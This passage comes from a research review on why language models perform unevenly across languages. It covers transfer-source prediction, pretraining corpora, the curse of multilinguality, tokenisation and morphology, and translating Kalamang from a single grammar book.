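NN-Rank's advantage was greatest when the candidates included small treebanks. It consistently ranked poor sources low, whereas LangRank placed them almost anywhere in the list. For named entity recognition, the difference was only one to three F1 points. NN-Rank was also less reliable for target languages that the model represents badly, though Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that no source would help such a language much. Most of the languages in both tests were Indo-European.

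Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested a similar idea on 12 African languages. They trained three models, all designed for African languages, on each source and tested them on the others, which took 816 runs over three tasks. As a predictor they used the cosine gap, which measures how much more similar the embeddings of a sentence and its translation are than those of two random sentences. They compared it with distance in the family tree, taken from URIEL. The first two columns of figures are rank correlations with the transfer scores, ignoring the sign:

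| Task and model | Cosine gap | Family distance | Cosine gap picked the best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, AfriBERTa | 0.56 | 0.45 | 36% |
| Tagging, AfroXLM-R | 0.49 | 0.65 | 27% |
| Tagging, Serengeti | 0.47 | 0.45 | 36% |
| Names, AfriBERTa | 0.60 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Names, AfroXLM-R | 0.37 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Names, Serengeti | 0.51 | 0.40 | 33% |

A random guess would pick the best source about 10% of the time, so both measures are useful, but they don't replace testing. Neither measure worked better for all three models. Idris and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be noise.

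Results from different models also have to be analysed separately. Within each model, a larger cosine gap went with better transfer of named-entity recognition. When Idris and colleagues pooled the results from all three models, the correlation became negative (−0.18), because AfriBERTa had the largest gaps and the lowest scores.

### Predicting transfer from typology alone

Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, asked whether one could predict transfer from Grambank and WALS without running a language model. They used scores for 552 pairs among 24 languages from ATLAS, an earlier project that measured how much pretraining on one language helps a model in another. They did not study taggers or parsers.

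Their predictor was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. It received 387 typological features for both languages in a pair and information on where they differed. The control was another random forest, which received only each language's script, family, genus, region and amount of Wikipedia text. These are the correlations between predicted and actual scores:

| Predictor | Test | Correlation |
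|---|---|---|
| Typological similarity as a single number | One language new | 0.04 |
| Non-typological control | One language new | 0.62 |
| Typological features | One language new | 0.705 |
| Typological features, stricter tuning | One language new | 0.58 |
| Typological features | Both languages new | 0.41 |

The typological features appear to beat the control, but with so few languages the difference could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.705 is also somewhat inflated, because Harmsen and colleagues tuned the random forest on the same languages they tested it on. When they left the test language out of the tuning, the correlation fell to 0.58. They did not report the same check for the control.

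The very low figure for overall similarity is more surprising, because a single similarity score should predict transfer reasonably well if transfer depended simply on how alike two languages are. The random forest may instead have learned which languages are generally good sources or targets. When only one language in a pair is new, the training data already includes the other in many pairs, and a general pattern, such as English usually helping, would be enough to get many predictions roughly right. That would also explain why the correlation falls to 0.41 when both languages are new, as they would be for someone working on two languages that ATLAS did not cover.

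English was the best source language on average in ATLAS. After Harmsen and colleagues adjusted for the amount of Wikipedia text, script, family and geography, Marathi and Filipino ranked highest. The order varied between runs, but English consistently lost its lead. They interpret this cautiously because the adjustment uses only 24 languages, without Spanish or German.

### Testing for shared syntax inside the model

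All of these studies compare scores from outside the model. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, intervened in the model's calculations to see whether it processes grammar in the same way in different languages. For agreement between subject and verb, the experiment went roughly as follows:

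1. Take two English sentences that differ only in number, such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".
2. Find a direction in the model's internal numbers that carries the difference between singular and plural.
3. Replace the singular value with the plural one and check that "are" becomes more likely than "is".
4. Make the same change, in the direction found for English, while the model processes an Italian sentence. If *sono* ("are") becomes more likely than *è* ("is"), the model uses at least part of the same mechanism for both languages.

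They did this with four models, 15 languages and three constructions. The other two were the gender of pronouns and questions such as "I know what she saw", where the object comes before the subject. The changes carried over between languages much more than in the controls, which included applying them to an unrelated construction. At all nine sentence positions they examined, the effect was stronger for languages with similar syntax in lang2vec. Language family alone explained the pattern poorly.

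They also found that some languages acted as hubs, meaning that learned directions transferred well both from them to other languages and from other languages to them. In the one model whose training data they could examine, hubs tended to be languages grammatically similar to the rest of the set (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). The amount of training text was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.23 for two constructions and 0.72 for the third. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages.

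This is more direct evidence that grammatical similarity affects transfer than the correlations with test scores. But 12 of the 15 languages are Indo-European, so similarity to the rest mostly means similarity to European languages. Boguraev and colleagues also found that typological similarity correlated with shared word pieces and related vocabulary, and they had too little data to separate the effects of the three. Nearly all the languages are widely spoken, so the results may not hold for languages that barely appear in the model's training data.

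### Does the skew in labelled data cause poor transfer?

The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language gains more from a related source than from an unrelated one.
2. Many families have no language with labelled training data.
3. Languages in those families therefore gain less from transfer.

On average, transfer works better when the source and target languages share a family. The estimated gain is about seven points, based on comparing different sources for the same target, and similar vocabulary adds to it. There are many exceptions, however. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) notes that the effect of linguistic similarity varies between tasks, and that transfer can work well without a shared family or script.

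Whether the second premise is true depends on whether one counts families or languages. Leaving out a creole, the 65 sources in de Vries and colleagues' experiment came from 12 of the 429 families and isolates in Glottolog, so the premise is true of most families. But these 12 include most of the largest families, which contain more than half of the world's languages. Many languages in these large families still have no close relative among the sources. For example, 45 of the 65 sources were Indo-European, Indonesian was the only Austronesian one, and none was Bantu.

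The conclusion is the hardest part to test, because languages without labelled relatives also tend to be missing from pretraining. Excluding the creole again leaves 104 of the 105 targets, and 19 of these had no other member of their family among the sources. Thirteen of those 19 (68%) were not in XLM-R's pretraining data, compared with 33 of the other 85 (39%). The 13 include seven Tupian languages of South America, Warlpiri in Australia and Chukchi in Siberia. Low scores in these languages could be due to the lack of labelled relatives or to their absence from pretraining.

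The other six (Basque, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese) are more informative because they were in the pretraining data. Japanese averaged below 50% across source families, and Korean, Thai and Vietnamese reached 60% at most. Basque and Indonesian belong to families that generally did better, so a language can do reasonably well without a labelled relative. The low scores of the other four may have more to do with writing systems than with family, since Japanese, Korean and Thai each have a script that no other target uses.

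Having a related source language also does not make up for a target language's absence from the pretraining data. In Idris and colleagues' experiments, 10 of the 12 African languages had at least one relative among the source languages, yet F1 was 25–27% higher for targets in the model's pretraining data. Taggers trained on Romanian averaged 81.5% on targets in XLM-R's pretraining data and 49.8% on the rest, many of which are Indo-European, like Romanian.

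The skew in labelled data therefore probably reduces transfer to neglected families, but less than their absence from pretraining does. De Vries and colleagues estimate that a related source language adds about seven points, plus any gain from its vocabulary, while pretraining on the target language adds 19 to 27. A better test would give a model equal amounts of text in every target language, then add and remove labelled data in related languages.

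## Text volume, tokenisation or grammar: what explains the gap in pretrained models

Models do badly in languages missing from their pretraining data, but they also do worse in many languages that are in it. There are three main explanations. The model may have seen too little text in the language, its tokeniser may split the words badly, or the grammar may be harder to learn. More text would solve the first problem, and a better tokeniser would solve the second. If the grammar were harder, the language would need more text than English, or a larger model, to reach the same standard.

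### What pretraining corpora contain

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) processed 96 of its snapshots, dating from 2013 to April 2024, and a language-identification program classed about 40% of the documents as English. Adding Russian, German, Spanish and French almost certainly brings the Indo-European share to well over half, though the family has 8% of the world's languages.

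After cleaning, the non-English documents became FineWeb2, a corpus of 5 billion documents. It counts a language once for each script it appears in:

| Documents | Language–script combinations |
|---|---|
| Any number | 1,868 |
| More than 100 | 1,226 |
| More than 1,000 | 474 |
| At least 10,000 | 203 |

Even the full list covers less than a quarter of the languages in Glottolog. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, so for most languages the web adds little to the religious text that researchers already had.

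Raw counts of web documents can also be far too high for small languages. The web has so much text in the major languages that even a low error rate in language identification produces many false matches. Penedo and colleagues note that more than 90% of the documents labelled as a small language can be in a large related one, and they used lists of distinctive words to remove such documents. Their test models for Swahili did best after they discarded nearly 65% of the documents labelled as that language.

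Developers can change each language's share of the training data by sampling some languages more heavily. Only 8% of the tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 were non-English (*ATLAS*; Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025), compared with roughly 40% for Apertus, an open Swiss model (*BLiMPPI*; Güven, Rogers et al., 2026). But heavier sampling can only repeat text that exists. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett et al., 2023) combined 24 public sources and found a billion tokens each for just 28 languages.

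### The curse of multilinguality

A model with a fixed number of parameters has limited capacity. Adding a language to its training data helps the others through shared words and structures, but leaves less capacity for each. The curse of multilinguality is the fall in performance per language when the lost capacity outweighs the benefit of sharing.

Chang and colleagues measured both effects by training over 10,000 small models in 252 languages. Each multilingual model had one target language, for which they varied the amount of text. They added text from ten other languages, choosing either the most or the least similar ones. They then estimated how much target-language text a model trained on that language alone would have needed to do equally well:

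| Target-language tokens | Added tokens | Parameters | Equivalent change in target-language text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 million, similar languages | 46 million | +33% |
| 1 million | 100 million, dissimilar languages | 46 million | +22% |
| 1 million | 1 billion, similar languages | 46 million | +22% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion, similar languages | 46 million | −63% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion, similar languages | 9 million | −88% |

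In the best case, 100 million tokens of similar languages helped about as much as 330,000 tokens of the target language, a ratio of roughly 300 to one. Data from other languages can therefore help a language with very little text, but it is a poor substitute for text in the language itself.

The benefit depended mainly on grammatical similarity, as measured by lang2vec. Grammatical similarity explained 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised the figure only to 26.4%. Chang and colleagues caution that grammatical similarity may be a proxy for relatedness. For well-resourced languages, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, and nobody seems to have explained why.

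Earlier researchers had suggested that the curse of multilinguality might just reflect the poorer tokenisation of each language in a multilingual model. Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own tokeniser, kept it the same throughout and still found the curse, which rules out this explanation for their models. However, their models were tiny by current standards, and the drop in performance was already smaller at 46 million parameters than at 9 million.

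### Larger models in ATLAS

Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure how two languages affect each other, they trained a model on equal amounts of both and compared it with one trained only on the target language. Suppose the single-language model reaches a certain level of performance after 42 billion tokens of Swahili. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens to match it, half of them Swahili, the other language has neither helped nor hurt, and its score is zero. If it needs fewer, the score is positive.

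They calculated scores for all pairs of 38 languages, but measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so the typical pair interfered even when the script was shared. Sharing a family also helped, but less than sharing a script. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much the other helped it (correlation −0.11), so help was often one-sided.

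Chang and colleagues found that grammar mattered most, whereas ATLAS found that script did. The tokenisers may explain the difference. ATLAS used one vocabulary for all languages, so languages with the same script could share many tokens. The separate tokenisers in Chang and colleagues' earlier study would have reduced that advantage.

Longpre and colleagues also fitted a formula for the cost of adding languages:

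*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β

Here *L* is the model's prediction error in a language, *K* the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens per language. *L*∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The estimates were 0.11 for φ and −0.04 for ψ, so as more languages are added, the model must be larger but each language needs slightly less text of its own.

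By this formula, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep performance constant with 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training computation grows about 3.8 times (1.4 × 2.74), slightly less than the number of languages. The curse is mild at this scale, though the larger model also takes more computation to run.

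This mainly benefits languages that already have plenty of text. The formula is based on eight languages and assumes an equal amount of fresh text for each language, which most languages in FineWeb2 do not have. Repeating text brings diminishing returns, which already appeared for Hindi and Swahili in ATLAS. The curse therefore explains some of the gap in small models, but a shortage of text is probably the bigger problem in large ones.

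### How tokenisers split words

A typical tokeniser starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent sequences until its vocabulary is full. Common English words usually end up as one token. Rarer words, and words with several endings, split into pieces that may not match their meaningful parts:

| Language | Word | Meaningful parts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | gathered | gather + ed | gather / ed |
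| Turkish | *arabaları*, "the cars" (as object) | araba + lar + ı | araba / ları |
| Croatian | *suučesnika*, "accomplice" (genitive) | suučesnik + a | su / uče / s / nika |
| Greek | *Αδριανής*, a name (genitive) | Αδριανή + ς | Α / δ / ριανής |

The English and Turkish splits are illustrations from *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025). The other two come from real tokenisers tested in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024). In the Turkish word, *lar* marks the plural and *ı* marks the object. If *ları* is a single token, the model has to learn separately that it contains the same plural ending as *arabalar*, "cars".

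A language's script also affects how many tokens its text needs. Many tokenisers start from bytes, and in UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, each consonant and each vowel sign takes three. The word "Hindi" therefore takes five bytes in English spelling and 18 in Devanagari (हिन्दी). A tokeniser trained on plenty of Hindi can merge those 18 bytes into one or two tokens, but one trained mostly on English may leave them split into many.

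Arnett and Bergen use the term "byte premium" for the ratio of the bytes a text needs in a given language to the bytes the same text needs in English. Some languages have premiums of up to 5. If a developer allots every language the same number of bytes, a language with a premium of 5 gets a fifth as much content as English.

### What bad tokenisation costs

Arnett and Bergen compared token counts on the same sentences translated into each language (FLORES-200), using a separate tokeniser for each. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which build words from a chain of separate endings, needed only 3.5% more tokens than fusional ones such as Spanish. Agglutinative languages have more tokens per word, but they use fewer words, and their tokens were slightly longer (3.25 characters against 2.92).

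Commercial models use a single tokeniser for all languages, and the differences can be much larger. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the gap, explains that languages with plenty of Latin-script text tend to get longer and more informative tokens, while many other scripts get short fragments. If a language needs three times as many tokens for the same text, users charged by the token pay three times as much, and only a third as much text fits into the model's context window, the amount it can process at once.

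It is less clear that extra tokens make a model worse. In Arnett and Bergen's experiments, the number of tokens needed for the same text had no significant relation to how well models predicted the language. But each model had its own tokeniser, so the result provides little evidence about scripts that get a small share of a common vocabulary. Longpre and colleagues tested this more directly by training models on one language with a multilingual vocabulary. These models needed more computation to perform as well as models with a vocabulary made for that language. However, the penalty from multilingual vocabularies and training data was greatest for English, so it can hardly explain why other languages lag behind English.

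### Is complex morphology harder to learn?

Turkish, an agglutinative language, has one ending for the plural and another for the object, while in Spanish *habló*, "he spoke", the single ending *-ó* marks past tense, person and number. Agglutinative languages therefore have very many word forms, often rare ones, which might be hard for a model to predict. However, Arnett and Bergen cite evidence that children acquire regular, transparent systems of endings early.

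Models have nevertheless tended to do worse in agglutinative languages. Arnett and Bergen confirmed this with published benchmark scores for several multilingual models and with Chang and colleagues' models of single languages. The difference remained after they controlled for the amount of training data, measured in tokens, and for language family. They then tested three possible causes:

| Possible cause | Languages | Result |
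|---|---|---|
| Tokenisers miss the boundary between stem and ending | 22 | They found it more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%) |
| Tokenisers use their vocabulary inefficiently | 53 | A small effect at most |
| The training data contains less content than its size suggests | 149 | No significant gap after adjusting for byte premium |

(Arnett and Bergen report 63 and 154 languages for the last two tests. Poelman and colleagues found that missing values had reduced these to 53 and 149.)

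The third test used Goldfish, a set of single-language models whose developers had scaled the training text by byte premium. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology.

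That conclusion is too strong. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 13 tries (*p* = 0.077). This is weak evidence of a gap, but it does not show that there is none.

Poelman and colleagues have more basic objections. The languages, the tokenisers, the tokenisers' vocabulary size and the training text all changed between the earlier experiments and the Goldfish one, and only three languages appeared in all three tests. The gap may have shrunk because of the adjustment for bytes or any of the other changes.

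They also question whether perplexity can be compared between languages at all. Suppose a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, while an English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both translations are correct, so the translator's choice determines which model looks better.

All the fusional languages in the 22-language test were Indo-European. This skew in the available languages makes it hard to tell an effect of grammar from an effect of family, or of the many other things European languages have in common.

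### Another way grammar might matter

Poelman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in how many different tokens can come next. In English, few tokens can follow the beginning of a word, whereas a Finnish stem can take many endings. They counted the different neighbours that tokens have within words in the proceedings of the European Parliament:

| Language | Type | Average number of different neighbours |
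|---|---|---|
| English | Fusional | 2.1 |
| Spanish | Fusional | 3.0 |
| German | Fusional | 4.0 |
| Lithuanian | Fusional | 6.3 |
| Estonian | Agglutinative | 6.3 |
| Finnish | Agglutinative | 7.1 |

Lithuanian is almost level with Estonian, which suggests that dividing languages into fusional and agglutinative is too crude. But Poelman and colleagues have not yet tested whether these counts predict how well models perform. All three agglutinative languages in the parliamentary data, including Estonian and Hungarian, are also Uralic, so this comparison, like the 22-language test, can't separate the effect of agglutination from that of language family.

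### Intrinsic difficulty or design?

Shani and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from design choices. Many differences shrink when researchers split words at meaningful boundaries, adjust for bytes or give languages equal amounts of content. They cite an early study of 21 languages in which the disadvantage of rich morphology largely disappeared when researchers replaced each word with its dictionary form. Basic word order did not reliably predict difficulty.

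Some of this evidence supports the opposite view just as well. Replacing words with their dictionary forms removes the morphology, so if the gap then disappears, morphology may well have caused it. The review also relies on Arnett and Bergen for the claim that morphology matters much less after controlling for tokenisation and data, so Poelman and colleagues' objections to that claim apply here too.

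The evidence on segmentation is stronger. If a model does better in Turkish with a tokeniser that follows the boundaries of Turkish endings, the improvement comes from the design, since the language has not changed. Shani and colleagues therefore treat morphology as harmful with some tokenisers or data budgets and nearly harmless with others. This seems the most sensible reading, but it makes the question of what explains the gap partly a matter of definition. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) notes that the way a tokeniser splits a language is closely tied to that language's morphology. An analysis that controls for tokenisation may therefore remove part of the effect of grammar.

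### Knowledge of WALS features

On the WALS quiz from Arčon and colleagues, guessing would average 23%, and always choosing the most common answer for each feature would score 54%. GPT-4o scored 37%, Llama 3.3 70B 27% and Gemma 3 27B 25%. These are older models, and newer ones may do much better.

Arčon and colleagues also checked which properties of a language predicted accuracy in the 100-language core sample. These are the importance scores for GPT-4o, where a higher number means a more useful predictor:

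| Property | Importance |
|---|---|
| Number of Wikipedia articles | 0.148 |
| Joshi and colleagues' resource class | 0.125 |
| Typological distance from English | 0.105 |
| Language family | 0.019 |

Text volume seems to matter most, followed closely by similarity to English. The low figure for language family means little, because the core sample has so few languages per family that the program had almost no data to learn from.

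The quiz is also only indirect evidence of a model's ability in a language. A model could learn from a grammar written in English that Maricopa puts the verb last without being able to read a sentence of Maricopa. A language with a large Wikipedia probably has a lot written about it as well as in it.

### Polarity items in 33 languages

Güven and colleagues tested grammar in use. A negative polarity item is a word such as "anymore", which is normal in "She does not drink milk anymore" but wrong in "She drinks milk anymore". They made 12,866 pairs of this kind, mostly from Universal Dependencies, and counted how often a model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%:

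| Model | English | Icelandic | Turkish | Average of 33 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1 | 68.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.6 | 57.4 | 92.9 | 88.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 98.6 | 87.2 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.1 | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.5 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 86.3 | 76.6 | 62.7 | 86.5 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 92.9 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 94.8 |

All the multilingual models did very well in English, but they differed widely in Icelandic. Icelandic grammar is the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the models and their training. Scores correlated with a language's frequency in Common Crawl for Llama, Qwen and Aya, but not for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers set out to cover many languages. However, Google has not published the exact mix of Gemma's training data, and the models also differ in their tokenisers.

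The Goldfish models, each trained on one language, give the clearest evidence that text volume explains the gap. The 1 GB models beat the much larger Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on average. With equal amounts of text, adjusted for byte premium, English no longer led and was about average at 100 MB and slightly below average at 1 GB.

Turkish shows how the three explanations can combine. With 100 MB of text, it had the lowest score of any language, 62.7. Turkish marks negation with a suffix inside the verb, as in *gelmedi*, "did not come", and Güven and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser obscures the suffix. Grammar and tokenisation probably cause the difficulty together, but ten times as much text largely overcame it, raising the score to 93.2.

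### Why Germanic languages scored lowest

Güven and colleagues also averaged the scores by family or branch. Germanic scored lowest for seven of the 12 multilingual models, although it includes English. Scores varied widely within the branch. The models averaged 98.5 in English and 98.2 in German, but 83.1 in Norwegian Nynorsk and 77.7 in Icelandic. The last two scores are imprecise because there were only 30 pairs for Nynorsk and 47 for Icelandic.

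Text volume does not fully explain the gap, because Germanic also came last among the Goldfish models. Polarity items in Germanic languages can appear in a wider range of contexts, such as questions and comparisons, which may make the rule for using them harder to learn. Flaws in the test sentences may also contribute. When speakers checked samples, they flagged 10% of the Danish pairs, 20% of the German and 30% of the English, but no more than 7% in languages where polarity items normally require negation. Güven and colleagues corrected or removed the flagged pairs, but they had checked only a sample.

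If the Germanic rule is harder, the volume of English text must more than offset the difficulty. A direct comparison of the two types of rule also showed little effect of grammar in large models. The multilingual models averaged 92.1 in languages where the items normally require negation and 91.8 in those with freer rules. For the Goldfish models, the difference was about three points.

Of the 33 languages in these results, 27 are Indo-European, and none is native to sub-Saharan Africa, the Americas or New Guinea. Languages from those regions could have a type of grammar that is much harder for models, and these scores would not reflect it.

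### How much each explanation accounts for

Text volume probably accounts for most of the gap. In the polarity test, training on ten times as much text cut the Goldfish models' average error rate from 13.5% to 5.2%, a far larger change than any difference between types of grammar. Volume also explains why the same language can be easy for one model and hard for another. The curse of multilinguality adds to the problem in small models, but ATLAS suggests that developers of large models can offset it with relatively few extra resources.

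Tokenisation affects price and speed more clearly than quality. Arnett and Bergen's best measure of tokenisation explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for morphological type. These figures come from models with a separate tokeniser for each language, so they probably understate the harm from a shared tokeniser that handles a script badly.

The 10% is a rough estimate of the effect of grammar when models have the same number of tokens. It may be too high, because it includes differences in content and language family, or too low, because the categories are coarse. After the adjustment for bytes, agglutinative languages still had about 8% higher perplexity, which could be a real effect or chance.

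To isolate the effect of the amount of content, Poelman and colleagues propose training two otherwise identical models for each language. One would get a fixed number of bytes, say 10 MB, and the other would get that number multiplied by the language's byte premium. Comparing the two within each language would avoid most of the problems of comparing perplexity between languages and show how much the adjustment helps.

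Separating all three explanations would take a larger experiment. Researchers would train models on translations of the same text in languages from many families, varying the amount of text and the tokeniser independently. In each language, they would test an ordinary tokeniser, one that splits words into morphemes, and raw bytes. The models would then answer the same questions in every language, to avoid comparing perplexities. The results would suggest volume as the cause if the gap closed with more text, or tokenisation if it closed with a different tokeniser. If agglutinative languages from unrelated families still did worse with every tokeniser and every amount of text, grammar would be the likely cause.

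The main obstacle is finding enough translated text. The European Parliament data has about 211,000 lines in 21 languages, but these are all Indo-European or Uralic, and for most other families the only long translated text is the Bible. Existing large models do not solve this, because researchers cannot control what they were trained on. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own approach. Artificial languages might help. For instance, a researcher could add Turkish-style endings to English text to change the grammar but keep the content, though the results might not hold for Turkish.

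## Kalamang: translating a language from one grammar book

Most languages will not have enough text to train a model any time soon. A model might still be able to translate such a language if the user puts reference material in the prompt. Researchers usually test this on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has almost no text on the web.

### A language with about 130 speakers

Kalamang is the language of two villages on a small island off the New Guinea coast. In *Kalamang*, Usher and Visser estimated that it had 100 to 200 speakers in 2016. In her doctoral dissertation, *A grammar of Kalamang* (2020), Visser counted about 130, all over 30. Children no longer learn the language, and she expects it to die out within about 50 years.

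Kalamang belongs to West Bomberai, a small family that many linguists place within Trans-New Guinea. Its mainland relatives, Iha and Mbaham, are also small languages. People on the neighbouring islands speak Uruangnirin, an unrelated Austronesian language. A model therefore has hardly any data to transfer from.

Visser's examples show some of the differences from English:

| Kalamang | Word for word | English |
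|---|---|---|
| *tumun emun koup* | child mother hugs | The child hugs the mother |
| *kaskas et-eir* | seagull animate-two | two seagulls |
| *im kansuor* | banana four | There are four bananas |
| *ma ma* | he he | He gives him something |

Kalamang puts the verb last and has no articles, tense endings or verb "to be". *Ma* can mean "he", "she" or "it". There are two words for "we": *pi* includes the listener and *in* does not. An English sentence with "we" can therefore have two correct translations.

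Words also change form when they take an ending. A final *p* becomes *w* before a vowel, so "snake" is *kip* but "my snake" is *kiwan*. A grammar explains rules like this, and without them a reader wouldn't know to look up *kiwan* under *kip* in a dictionary.

### The benchmark

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, including Visser, introduced the test in 2023 in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. It is usually called MTOB, for "Machine Translation from One Book". According to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the benchmark, it supplies:

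- Visser's grammar, in full
- two shorter extracts, of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens
- a Kalamang–English word list
- 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations

The test itself has 50 short sentences in each direction. One of them means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold".

The main score is chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares sequences of one to six characters in the model's translation with those in a human one. If the correct word is *kiwan* and the model writes *kipan*, four of the five letters match, and so do two of the four pairs of neighbouring letters (*ki* and *an*). BLEU compares whole words, so *kipan* would get no credit. But chrF largely ignores word order. A variant, chrF++, also counts matching words and pairs of words.

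### Results with the whole book

The models of 2023 could not take in the whole grammar at once. The best score into Kalamang was 45.8, compared with 57.0 for a person who did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same materials. In 2024 Google gave the full book to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process a million tokens, and it scored 59.1. These figures come from Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, who repeated the test with GPT-4.1. The other scores below come from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that ran the test on its own model and several competitors:

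| Model | No material | Full book |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (later version) | 16.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4 | 58.2 |

(Elsewhere in their paper, Shaw and colleagues give 56.6 for GPT-4.1.)

Without the material, the models could hardly translate. With it, the best ones did about as well as the human learner. But the learner was a beginner, so even these models were far from translating as well as a speaker.

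GPT-4.1's result, from August 2025, appears to be the newest published score for a large general model given the full materials. Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones may well do better.

### Explanations or example sentences?

A grammar book contains both explanations, such as the rule that turns *kip* into *kiwan*, and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models were learning from the explanations or the examples.

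They used the formatting of the book to pull out its glossed sentences and its pairs of words or phrases. The remaining text, about four-fifths of the book, was the explanations. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part separately, combined the two sets of test sentences into one set of 100, and scored the translations with chrF++:

| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
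|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and slightly lowered the score into English. When Aycock and colleagues formatted the glossed sentences more cleanly, using only those sentences scored 33.7 into Kalamang, just 0.7 below using the whole book. Selecting a few relevant examples for each word worked even better into Kalamang, with less than a hundredth of the text.

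They also found that the scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. By this account, the explanations help mainly because they mention some Kalamang words. Results from a small version of NLLB support the argument. After about an hour of training on the book's example sentences, it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, though only 28.6 into English.

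The conclusion that models make no effective use of grammatical explanations is somewhat too strong. Explanations alone doubled the score compared with giving the model nothing, and the link with vocabulary doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the rules. Glosses are also a form of grammatical explanation, and removing them from the cleaned-up sentences lowered the score for translation into Kalamang from 33.7 to 26.6. But glosses also translate individual words, which may be the main reason they help.

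Later experiments mostly agree that examples matter more. GPT-4.1 scored 56.7 on Kalamang with sentence pairs and 58.2 when Shaw and colleagues added the grammar, a difference well within the margin of error. *Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) compared the same kinds of material in 16 languages. According to Shaw and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo did better in 13 of them with just the dictionary and sentences than with the full grammar.

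### Training a model to use the material

The models in these tests had not been trained to translate from a grammar. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this with languages other than Kalamang. For each sentence, the model received dictionary entries, similar sentences and two passages from a grammar. It produced several translations, and the training reinforced those with higher chrF scores.

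When the prompt included all the material, the training raised the model's score for translating into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. The average over five languages not used in training, including Kalamang, rose from 18 to 27. Ordinary training on correct translations lowered that average to 9. Skill in using reference material can therefore carry over to unrelated languages, but whether it does depends on the training method.

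Šnajdr and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of the material:

| Material | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar passages | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No sentence pairs | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None of the three | 17.0 | 19.7 |

The grammar book again contributed least. But the program chose the two passages from it by how closely their letters matched the sentence, so they may often have been irrelevant.

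### Can models follow rules without examples?

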